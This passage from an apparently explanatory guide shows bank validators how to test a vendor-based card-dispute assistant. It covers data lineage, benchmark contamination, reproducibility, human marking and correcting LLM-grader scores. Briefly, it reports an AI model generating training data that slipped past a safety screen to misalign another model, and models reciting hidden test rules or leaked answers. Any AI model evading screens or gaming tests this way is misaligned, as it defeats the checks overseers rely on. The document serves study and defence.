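Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge the method's limits. Rare answers may never appear in the sample, nobody can verify from outside that the runs are independent, and the result holds only for the model, prompt and configuration tested. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't overcome these limits. Breeden points out that the explanation is just more generated text, since the model has no access to its own inner workings.

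The bank should ask the vendor for the rest. iason recommends contracts that require advance notice of material changes and documents on intended use, limitations and test evidence. The bank should also ask how long it can keep using a fixed version, because vendors sometimes withdraw old versions at short notice. The 2011 guidance gave more detailed advice on vendors than its replacement does and, according to IBM, also stressed in-house understanding and a plan in case the vendor relationship ends.

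The validation report should record as unknown anything the vendor won't disclose, which usually includes the training data and often any hidden instructions or filters on the vendor's side. If the report omits these items, readers could assume that the validator checked them and found no problem. Breeden advises banks to document their own prompts and tuning instead of trying to audit the vendor's model. That is reasonable, since the bank controls much of what shapes an answer. The bank can see the instructions, the documents and usually the retrieved passages, which is all the validator needs to predict the deadline error.

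### Is behavioural testing enough?

A design review is useful even when the system will also be tested. Aerospace engineers, for example, analyse how parts could fail before anything flies. Some people would still skip the review and watch what the system does. *You Cannot Inspect an AI System Into Trustworthiness* (rolibosch) argues that serious fields establish trust by observing effects, and that aerospace tests the built article instead of trusting the specification. This is partly right, because design documents can be out of date or flattering, and a plausible account of why a system should work is no evidence that it does.

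Tests alone are not enough, because they cover only the cases someone thought of. Garcia-Lorite and Merino call exhaustive validation infeasible because people can express one task in so many ways. A larger test set helps only partly. *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (2025) describes an evaluation of more than a thousand outputs, with language models helping to write the test data, but no question would test a rule that both the people and the models missed.

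In the example, suppose one conversation in 200 depends on the later-delivery exception. That is 1,000 conversations a month, but the developer's 400 questions would include only about two such cases. The chance that a random sample of 400 contains none is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even if one appeared, a grader working from the main policy could mark "too late" as correct. So the developer could easily have missed a flaw that a validator can find by reading four documents.

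The design review can also be wrong. The fourth document might rank higher than expected, or the model's reply might include a question about what the customer bought. The validator therefore records the prediction and later tests it with stress cases built to trigger the missed exceptions.

The prediction also helps in choosing a repair. Entrepreneur's *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary* argues that eliminating a whole class of failures early reduces risk more than catching individual failures late. Fetching four passages instead of three might fix the answer to the concert question, but another rule may require five. Putting each rule and its exceptions in the same passage would address the whole class of failures, provided the bank keeps them together when it edits its policies.

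## Tracing the data: sources, test sets and leakage

The design review took the developer's documents and test questions at face value. The validator next has to find out where they came from by reading the data lineage, the record of each item's origin and later handling. The main worry for testing is contamination, which means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the data used to build or tune the system. A system can score well on a contaminated test but do worse on questions that weren't in that data.

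### Four bodies of data

The card-dispute assistant depends on the text the base model learned from, the examples the developer used to tune it, the documents it retrieves, and the developer's test set. The tuning data here are worked examples in the assistant's instructions, each pairing a customer's question with a good answer. Some developers also retrain the model on such examples.

| Data | Records to ask for | Spot checks |
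|---|---|---|
| Base model's training data | Model version and cut-off date; the vendor's report on removing test questions; a statement of its rights to the data | Find out which of the bank's own pages were public before the cut-off date |
| Tuning data | Author, date, source and version of each example; permission to use real conversations; later edits; the labellers and their written rules | Have two people relabel 50 examples without seeing the old labels; search for personal details; compare with the test set |
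| Retrieval documents | Owner, effective date and version; licences for outside material; how the developer split and edited the text | Trace 20 current rules to the stored passages; look for withdrawn documents |
| Test set | Author, date and source of each question; every dropped question and the reason; who graded the answers; a log of every run | Compare the log with the version history of the instructions; reread the dropped questions; look for copies in the other data |

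The validator can learn least about the base model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to test the integrity of so much training data. A bank that writes its own test has some protection, because a question written after the cut-off date and never published can't have been in the training data. Questions copied from the bank's public help pages may have been in it. Leakage may also have affected the choice of base model, if the developer relied on benchmarks, the published test sets used to compare models.

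Some vendors report how they removed test questions from their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a group of open models, describes a search of all the training data for questions from 208 benchmarks. Matches were rare, at most 0.026% of the documents in any one source, and about two thirds of the documents the developers removed came from four datasets. But they removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so the clean-up helps little when a bank compares models on one of the other 190.

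Tuning examples often come from real conversations, so they can contain personal details. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest checking for these with pattern-matching software, which finds text in a fixed format, such as card numbers and email addresses. The software will miss a customer who is identifiable only from the story of their dispute, so somebody should also read a sample of the examples.

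*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies errors from outdated retrieval documents as faults in how the system's parts fit together, separate from model errors. Testing won't reveal these errors if the developer wrote the answer key from the same outdated policy, so the spot check starts with the current rules and compares the stored passages against them.

### How the developer made the test set

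The test set deserves most of the validator's time, because the reported 94% depends on it and the developer has no good excuse for missing records. The first thing to check is who wrote the questions, since someone who also wrote the assistant's instructions will tend to write questions that the instructions already cover, in the bank's vocabulary instead of the customer's.

Developers drop questions for good reasons, such as ambiguity or a change in the rules, but they are more likely to notice that a question is ambiguous when the assistant has just got it wrong. Suppose the developer had started with 420 questions and, after the first run, dropped 20 that the assistant got wrong. The score on the full set would have been 376 ÷ 420, or 89.5%, below the bank's pass mark of 90%. The validator should ask for the original list and judge the dropped questions without seeing the assistant's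 answers.

Adjusting the instructions after seeing failures is ordinary development work, but it turns the test set into tuning data. If a developer tries ten equally good versions of the instructions and keeps the one with the highest score, luck alone will put that score on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, or 1.8 points with 400 questions, assuming the ten scores are independent. The real excess would probably be smaller, since the versions would tend to fail on the same questions. Deliberate repairs can raise the score further, because the developer fixes the failures found in the test and leaves the others in place. The validator can spot this pattern by comparing the dates of the test runs with the dates of the edits.

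*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried out ways of improving models' behaviour. The experiment kept the agents strictly separate from the test data. Only the evaluation program had permission to read the test items, and the agents submitted a trained model and got back aggregate scores. A bank could copy this arrangement cheaply, but it would still need the log of runs, because a developer who sees only aggregate scores can submit many versions and keep one that scored well by chance.

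### Looking for leaked questions

**Shared word sequences.** The simplest search lists every run of, say, eight consecutive words in a test question and looks for the same runs in the training data. "How long do I have to dispute a charge on my card" has twelve words and therefore five such runs. Changing "dispute" to "challenge" alters all five, so the search would no longer find a match. The *K2-Horizon* developers used eight-word runs, gave rare ones more weight, and acknowledged that the search would not find paraphrased or translated questions. A buyer who can't see the training data can search the web instead, but finding a page there doesn't prove that the model learned from it.

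**Similarity of meaning.** A more thorough search uses embeddings, as retrieval does, to find the training items closest in meaning to each test question. A person or a language model then judges whether each pair matches. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, whose training data is public, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. They found same-meaning copies of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the copies.

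This method misses copies too. In a check against hand-labelled pairs, the language model used as judge missed 30% of CodeForces matches in which the two problems only partly coincide. The definition is also broad. It counts any training item that could teach a model enough to solve the test problem, and some people would consider training on such items legitimate practice.

To measure the effect on scores, the same team trained three models on data that included reworded copies of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at a rate they considered realistic. Scores on the other half, which had no copies in the added data, were about 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the cleanly trained model got worse. Even so, deleting the copied questions from a test may not remove all the inflation in its scores.

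**Completing a test item.** A validator without the training data can give the model the first part of a test question and see whether it writes the rest word for word. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, checked this method on seven models that anyone can download. It often gives false alarms when few words remain. Given the first 60% of each problem in a mathematics benchmark, one model came close enough to be flagged on 31.5% of the problems with eight or fewer words left, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25. Given the first 80% of problems from a 2026 contest held after all the models were released, the models still completed 6.2% exactly. Those problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess.

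Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of an item and leaving at least 15 words for it to complete, so an item needs at least 38 words. Many customer questions about card charges are shorter. The method also misses leaks. Earlier researchers found that one base model could finish over half of the mathematics problems exactly, yet a model derived from it showed almost no such recall. Anand thinks the derived model may still benefit from the leak without recalling the wording, but doesn't regard this as proven. He advises treating a negative result as weak evidence that nothing leaked.

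If a model does much better on published questions than on new ones, the published ones may have been in its training data, or the new ones may be harder. Statistical versions of this comparison also measure how well the model predicts each text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three detection methods on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, and the methods gave the right result in only 201 of 335 cases. The best method needed a comparison set of the same kind of text that was certainly not in the model's training data, and auditors seldom have one.

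*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) gives two reasons for such failures, a mismatched comparison set and a sample that is too small. The first is easy to avoid if the developer plans ahead. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends holding back a randomly chosen part of the questions when the test is new, so that the two parts differ only by chance. A small sample is harder for a bank to overcome. With 400 questions in use, 100 held back and scores near 94%, a gap of less than about 5 points between the two parts could easily be due to chance.

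### How much has leaked

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which used a stronger form of the completion test on four public base models and 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model produced all of it, with any options or accompanying text and the reference answer, and none of this had been in the input. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases.

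They also recalculated each model's average score over the 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. In the table below, HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems and OpenBookQA is a set of 500 science questions.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
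| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, so a developer who had picked it for its average would have relied on a score that came largely from memorization. The adjusted figures are rough, however. They understate a model's ability where it could have solved a leaked question unaided, and overstate it where the strict rule misses a leak. The rule seems to miss leaks in HumanEval+, which reuses the HumanEval problems with different reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of those problems, but only 6.1% counted as leaked because the solutions had to match as well. On WinoGrande, another benchmark, all four models produced 12.6% to 14.4% of the questions, probably because the questions come in nearly identical pairs and a model can work out one from the other. The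 researchers also caution that finding no matches doesn't show that the training data were clean.

Grading rules can leak as well as questions. In the same study, Kimi K3.1 Pro attempted 63 tasks from a benchmark for AI agents. It appeared to state rules from the hidden tests that nobody had given it on nine of those tasks, compared with one for its predecessor.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran three tests in March on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject, and flagged the 13.8% for which the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They then reworded 100 other questions to describe key names indirectly, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Finally, they hid a wrong answer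 option or one word of the question and asked the models to fill the gap. By this measure, the models had memorised 72.5% of the questions on average.

The gap between 13.8% and 72.5% probably comes more from the methods than from the models. A capable reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so the higher figure probably includes many false alarms. Indirect wording can also make a question harder, even for someone who has never seen it. There are signs of problems in the data too. The drop is 11.5 points in the paper's breakdown by subject but 7.0 in its breakdown by model, and one strong model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options. The web search is the most useful part for a bank, which could run it on its own test questions in an afternoon.

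### When the test itself is faulty

Leakage and bad test design can reinforce each other, as they did in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after experts screened the problems, and developers widely adopted it. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to do the same.

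OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The company audited 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found material faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested. Since OpenAI looked only at problems that a model tended to fail, the audit could have missed tests that accept bad fixes.

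To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. A model that has memorized the required function name can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail without knowing the name. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder leaks. The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

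### Why screening can't certify training data

A vendor may tell the bank that it has screened its training data for test questions, personal details or harmful content, but passing a screen doesn't prove that the data is free of them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI model, given enough attempts, could produce training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaved against its developers' intentions. The exercise was deliberately one-sided, and the paper describes such screens as one of several defences.

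Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace open records of where data came from. If the vendor won't provide those records, the validator should write down exactly what the search covered. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, suggests recording the access the auditor had, the rate of false alarms, and the time between the test's publication and the model's cut-off date. It also notes that a test that is clean now may later enter training data, so the entry needs a date.

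### Rescoring the 400 questions

For the card-dispute assistant, the validator compares the test questions with the worked examples in the instructions, first by shared words and then by meaning, and reads the closest pairs. Of the 400 questions, 38 are near-copies of an example. The version history suggests this happened innocently, when the developer pasted failed questions and their correct answers into the instructions after early test runs.

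The grader had accepted the assistant's answers to all 38. Without them, 376 − 38 = 338 acceptable answers remain out of 400 − 38 = 362 questions, which gives 93.4%. The standard error is

√(0.934 × 0.066 ÷ 362) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 points.

| Treatment of the 38 copies | Acceptable answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 376 of 400 | 94.0% | 91.7% to 96.3% |
| Remove them | 338 of 362 | 93.4% | 90.8% to 95.9% |
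| Mark them wrong | 338 of 400 | 84.5% | None, since this is a worst case |

The validator should report the middle row. Marking the copies wrong, as the November study did with leaked questions, would assume the assistant could answer none of them without help. That is hard to believe when it answers 93.4% of the others correctly. The assistant still clears the 90% bar, but the lower end of the interval is now 0.8 points above the bar, down from 1.7.

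The perfect score on the 38 copies is only weak evidence that the examples helped. If each copy had the same 93.4% chance of being accepted as the other questions, the grader would accept all 38 about 7% of the time (0.934³⁸). A better check is to replace the copied examples with others of the same kind, rerun the 38 questions and count the failures. Deleting the examples would be a less fair test, because they may also teach the assistant the right tone and format.

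Removing the copies also changes the mix of questions. The examples stay in the instructions after launch, so they will also help customers who ask about those situations. If such customers make up 2% of the total and always get acceptable answers, the overall rate is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 93.4%, or about 93.5%. If they make up 9.5%, as in the test, the overall rate is the original 94.0%. The validator could use a month of real enquiries to see which figure is closer.

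The 362 remaining questions may also be partly contaminated. The developer could see them while editing the instructions, and the examples may have improved the answers to similar questions, much as training on half of MuSR raised scores on the other half. Deleting more questions cannot correct for that, so the validator needs questions that the developer has never seen.

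## Repeating the developer's tests and checking the grading

Before drawing new questions, the validator checks the developer's reported 94.0% by rerunning the same test on all 400 questions, including the 38 near-copies. The validator then checks the marks, since a grader that wrongly accepts an answer will probably accept it in every rerun.

Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an article for bank risk managers, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability means that controlled reruns give comparable results, and reproducibility means that an independent party can recreate the procedure and get a comparable spread of results. A developer can demonstrate repeatability without outside help, but reproducibility requires someone else to work from the developer's records, which may be incomplete.

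### What to hold fixed

| Part of the test | What to record | How a careless rerun goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and provider | A name such as "latest" points to a different model a month later |
| Instructions | Full text, including the worked examples | The validator tests a newer draft than the developer did |
| Retrieval index | A frozen copy of the documents, their embeddings and the search settings | A policy update changes the right answer as well as the assistant's |
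| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit, random seed and reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before it answers) | The software leaves out a setting and the vendor's default applies |
| Date and tools | The date the system receives, and frozen replies from any tools | A charge that was 50 days old in the first test is 80 days old in the second |
| Test code | Code version, retries and the rules for reading an answer | The code retries failed questions until they pass |
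| Grader | Model version, marking instructions and answer key | The score moves although the answers are the same |

Most of this list matches official advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them. Its *Best Practice* recommends recording the model version, provider, code version and all settings, and keeping full logs of the answers and the grader's decisions. The document builds on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

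Records can also be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes two such faults in experiments with AI agents on financial back-office tasks. For one vendor's models, the logs showed a temperature of zero, but the software had left the setting out of its requests, so the models ran at the vendor's default. When the software couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default decision that the logs didn't distinguish from a real one, so three unreadable answers in a row would have counted as perfect agreement.

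A log can be consistent and still have gaps. In a later experiment in *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from the records of 48 runs. Repeats of the same task still agreed perfectly, because the same calls were missing from each. The deletions showed up only when the records were compared with a second record, made as each tool finished. A validator could similarly check a sample of the developer's logs against the vendor's usage records.

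### Why answers vary at zero temperature

The same question often gets different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely next word. The standard explanation now comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025.

Computers round as they add, so the order of the numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model's probabilities come from very long sums of this kind.

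A machine that adds numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time, so rounding causes variation only when the order changes. The order changes because a server handles requests from many users together, in a batch, and splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change the last digits of the probabilities. This usually has no visible effect, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

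Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at zero temperature, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch of requests being processed, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The rewritten calculations are slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

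LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work to offer repeatable output. A bank that runs its own model can therefore choose repeatable output, with some trade-off, but one that buys access through a vendor's interface depends on what the vendor offers.

Hardware can also affect scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at zero temperature on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and its scores on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth over 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation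 was about 1 point. The two models that don't reason at length had standard deviations below 2 points on both tests. Doing the arithmetic with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation. Yuan and colleagues advise evaluators with enough computing resources to run a test several times with some randomness and report the average with error bars.

The effect also varies within an answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it on several kinds of chip and found it negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for words with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8. In the earlier example, the model gave "60" a 97% chance, so rounding should hardly ever change the deadline. It is more likely to change whether the sentence opens with "You have" or "You can".

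### Identical text, same meaning, same verdict

Whether two runs agree depends on what the validator compares. The table compares three possible answers with "You have 60 days from the date of the charge."

| Second answer | Identical text? | Same meaning? | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can dispute the charge up to 60 days after its date." | No | Yes | Yes, both pass |
| "You have 60 days from the date of the charge. Please keep your receipt." | No | No, it adds advice | Yes, both pass |
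| "You have 90 days from the date of the charge." | No | No | No, it fails |

The wrong answer is the closest in wording, differing by one character in 45, so identical text is a poor target for a customer-service assistant. Checking for it is still useful, because a system that normally gives identical answers and suddenly stops has probably changed.

Verdicts are what the pass rate counts, but they can hide a change in meaning. An answer of "90 days" and an answer of "30 days" both fail, though they would harm customers in different ways. When exact repetition is impossible, Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend measuring how much the meaning varies. Informa Connect cites a peer-reviewed study of a banking assistant that did this with semantic entropy. The method groups repeated answers by meaning, finds the share *p* of answers in each group, and computes

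entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same and 1 if they split evenly between two meanings. If 97 answers in 100 give a deadline of 60 days and 3 give 90, the entropy is 0.19. If the split is 80 to 20, it is 0.72. Entropy measures only disagreement, so an assistant that always gives the same wrong deadline also scores 0.

Studies of financial tasks give very different figures depending on which of these they measure. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on questions about company filings, client summaries and database queries, with 16 runs per condition. At zero temperature, two small models produced identical text every time, while the largest, with 120 billion parameters, did so 12.5% of the time. These results are too limited to support the paper's conclusion that small models suit all regulated tasks and that the largest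 does not comply. Sixteen runs leave an interval of 3.5% to 36.0% around the low figure, five models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences, and a model that produces identical text every time may be making the same mistake each time.

The same paper has a more useful measure, factual drift, which counts two answers as different only if they cite different sources or their numbers differ by more than 5%. A bank would have to set its own tolerance, since a 5% tolerance treats 60 days and 62 days as the same.

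Newer models vary a good deal in how they reach an answer. In July 2026 Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases, half of them compliance alerts and half data errors. On average, 94% to 95% of a case's runs gave its most common decision, but only 45% to 52% followed its most common path, meaning the same tool calls in the same order with the same inputs and results. In one case, all three runs passed the problem to a person, but one searched the history for the wrong term and found nothing, while the others found a record of 50 similar cases. The card-dispute assistant could likewise give the right deadline after retrieving the wrong passage, so the validator records the passages as well as the answer.

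The number of repeats also affects how often all the runs agree. Suppose a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The chance that all the runs agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, with three runs, but 43% with eight. Khatchadourian points out that evaluators who compare two systems on this measure should run both the same number of times.

### Five repeats of the 400 questions

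The validator runs the 400 questions five times, and the developer's grader passes 376, 374, 372, 378 and 375 answers. The average is 375, or 93.75%. The standard deviation between runs is

√((1² + 1² + 3² + 3² + 0²) ÷ 4) ≈ 2.2 questions,

or about 0.6 percentage points. The developer's 376 is well within this range, so the validator has reproduced the score.

The developer's confidence interval, 91.7% to 96.3%, would have been too wide for judging reruns. It allows for a different sample of questions, but a rerun uses the same ones. A rerun with 368 passes, or 92.0%, would fall inside the interval but more than three standard deviations below the average of the five repeats. After such a result, the validator would look for something that had changed, such as a document in the retrieval index.

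Results for individual questions are more informative than the totals. Suppose 368 questions pass in all five runs, 18 fail in all five, and 14 pass in some runs and fail in others. The developer can read the 18 consistent failures and fix their causes. The other 14 are harder to deal with because a customer who asks one of them gets an acceptable answer only about half the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 AI models with five runs per task, argues that evaluators should report this pattern. Two systems can have the same average score even if one fails on the same questions in every run, which developers can work on, and the other fails unpredictably.

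The breakdown also shows how a retry rule could change the score. The assistant scores 382 out of 400, or 95.5%, if a question counts as passed when at least one of five attempts succeeds, and 92.0% if all five must succeed. Informa Connect recommends reporting the range and the worst cases alongside the average, since an average over 20 runs can hide a single run that left out something essential.

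Repeating the test does little to improve the precision of estimates for other questions. The five runs produced 2,000 answers, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points. That is too low, because the answers cover only 400 questions, most of which had the same result every time. Allowing for that, the standard error is about 1.1 points, barely better than the 1.2 from a single run. NIST's report AI 800-3 makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy", which covers similar questions outside the set. ExecutiveGov reports that the two may differ and need separate calculations.

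The five close scores show that the developer reported the test honestly and that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. They don't show that the roughly 375 accepted answers were right, because the same grader marked them all. They also don't show how the assistant would do on questions the developer had never seen.

### The test system and the live system

The assistant that customers use may behave differently from the one that was tested. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that the test and production environments can produce different answers to the same prompt with the same sampling settings, and suggest that validators check this themselves.

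One common cause is the way a provider runs the model. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, providers may offer the same model with different input length limits, or with quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A faulty configuration can also weaken a model in ways that are hard to see in an average score. Some faults depend on traffic. Khatchadourian and Franco report that in September 2025 Anthropic traced odd output from its Claude models to a software error that affected only certain batch sizes, so a test on a quiet server could have missed it.

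The easiest check is to compare the files and confirm that the instructions, documents, filters and settings are identical in both environments. Next, the validator compares the passages that each system retrieves for the 400 questions. Retrieval normally varies much less between runs than the written answers do, so a difference here usually means that the two systems hold different documents. The validator compares answers last, sending the questions through the live system at busy and quiet times, with any tool that could change a customer's account switched off.

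If the live system passed 360 of the 400, far below the 372 to 378 of the test runs, the validator could look for the cause by running the test model with the live documents, and then the live model with the test documents. When customers ask follow-up questions, the live system may also add the earlier conversation to the model's input. A developer's test that starts a new conversation for every question can't detect problems this causes.

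### Marking by people

The pass rate is only as reliable as the marking, and the best available check is for people to mark the answers against a written standard. For the card-dispute assistant, the standard could require an answer to give the correct deadline and the date it runs from, name every document the customer has to send, and contain no false statement about the customer's rights. It should also settle awkward cases in advance, such as whether an answer passes if the deadline is right but the telephone number is out of date. The standard has to cover all the bank's policies, including the exception for later delivery, or the markers will approve the same wrong answers as a grader that knows only the main rule.

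Markers need to know the subject. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people familiar with gang activity and people unfamiliar with it disagreed strongly over how to label the same material. For the bank, staff who handle disputes are a better choice than general contractors, provided they didn't help build the assistant. They should work without seeing the automatic grade or each other's marks.

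Suppose two markers assess the developer's original 400 answers, with this result:

| | Marker B accepts | Marker B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Marker A accepts** | 360 | 6 |
| **Marker A rejects** | 6 | 28 |

They agree on 388 answers, or 97%. That sounds better than it is, because two people who each accept 91.5% of the answers at random would agree 84.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

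kappa = (0.970 − 0.844) ÷ (1 − 0.844) ≈ 0.81.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The value here, 0.81, is high by the usual conventions. A low kappa would suggest that the standard is unclear, and the bank should then rewrite the standard before anyone relies on the marks. Here a third person decides the 12 disputed answers, accepting six and rejecting six, so the final count is 366 acceptable answers out of 400, or 91.5%.

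The markers should also report mistakes in the answer key. Researchers at Princeton University found that errors in the answer key of a customer-service benchmark had made AI agents look overconfident, because the agents lost marks on tasks they had solved correctly. Nearly all the agents looked better at predicting their own success once the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

### Language models as graders

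People can mark 400 answers, but not thousands every week. Developers therefore often use a language model to grade them, giving it the question, the assistant's answer, a reference answer and marking instructions. The developer of the card-dispute assistant did this.

Language models used as graders have well-documented biases. They tend to favour longer answers and text from their own family of models, and when they compare two answers, the order affects the result. A grader can also share the assistant's blind spots, particularly if both models come from the same vendor, and so miss the errors the assistant is most likely to make. Some of these faults are easy to test for. The validator can add two polite but empty sentences to a failed answer and see whether it now passes, or delete a required document from a good answer and see whether the grader detects the omission.

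Comparing the developer's grader with the final human marks gives this table:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic grader passes** | 362 | 14 |
| **Automatic grader fails** | 4 | 20 |

The grader agrees with people on 382 answers, or 95.5%, but a grader that passed everything would agree on 366, or 91.5%. A developer therefore could not use the 95.5% figure alone as proof that the grader works. Its important weakness is that it passes 14 of the 34 answers that people reject (right-hand column). Suppose most of the 14 leave out a document the customer has to send and none is a critical error. Such omissions are easy to miss in a fluent answer because every sentence in it is true.

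For some requirements, a simple rule works better than a language model. A few lines of code can check whether an answer names each required document, and they will give the same result every time. But the code may fail an answer that says "two months" instead of "60 days", so the bank could use rules for the fixed facts and a language model for the rest.

Informa Connect recommends that the grader have its own validation file, with defined criteria, comparison with expert marks, sensitivity tests and control over changes. Chehbouni and colleagues offer a fuller checklist of 45 questions. Several would be useful to a sceptical validator, such as whether the answers used to test the grader included hard cases, how many models and prompts the developer tried, and when the developer stopped adjusting them. The last two matter because a developer can tune a grader's instructions to a set of human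 marks, just as they can tune an assistant to its test questions. The grader will then agree with those marks more closely than it would with human marks on new answers.

### Correcting the score

If the validator knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to correct the pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The passes are a mixture of correct answers rightly passed and wrong answers wrongly passed:

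observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders and adds a confidence interval.

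To estimate the two rates, the validator needs answers that people have already marked, known as a calibration set. Wrong answers are scarce. At a true rate of 91.5%, people would have to mark almost 1,200 answers to find 100 wrong ones. The validator therefore collects 200 correct answers from the current assistant and 100 wrong ones, mostly from its earlier versions. The grader passes 198 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 99% and its specificity is 60%. The corrected score is

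(0.94 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.99 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.54 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 0.915,

or 91.5%. Human marking of the developer's 400 answers confirms it, with 366 accepted.

A lenient grader can sometimes make a score too low. This one fails 1% of correct answers and passes 40% of wrong ones, and the two errors cancel when the true share of correct answers is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.01), or 97.6%. The raw score is too high below that point and slightly too low above it, where few wrong answers remain to be passed by mistake.

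The correction also adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues combine three sources of error, namely the 400 test answers, the 100 wrong calibration answers and the 200 correct ones. In the example, the standard error is

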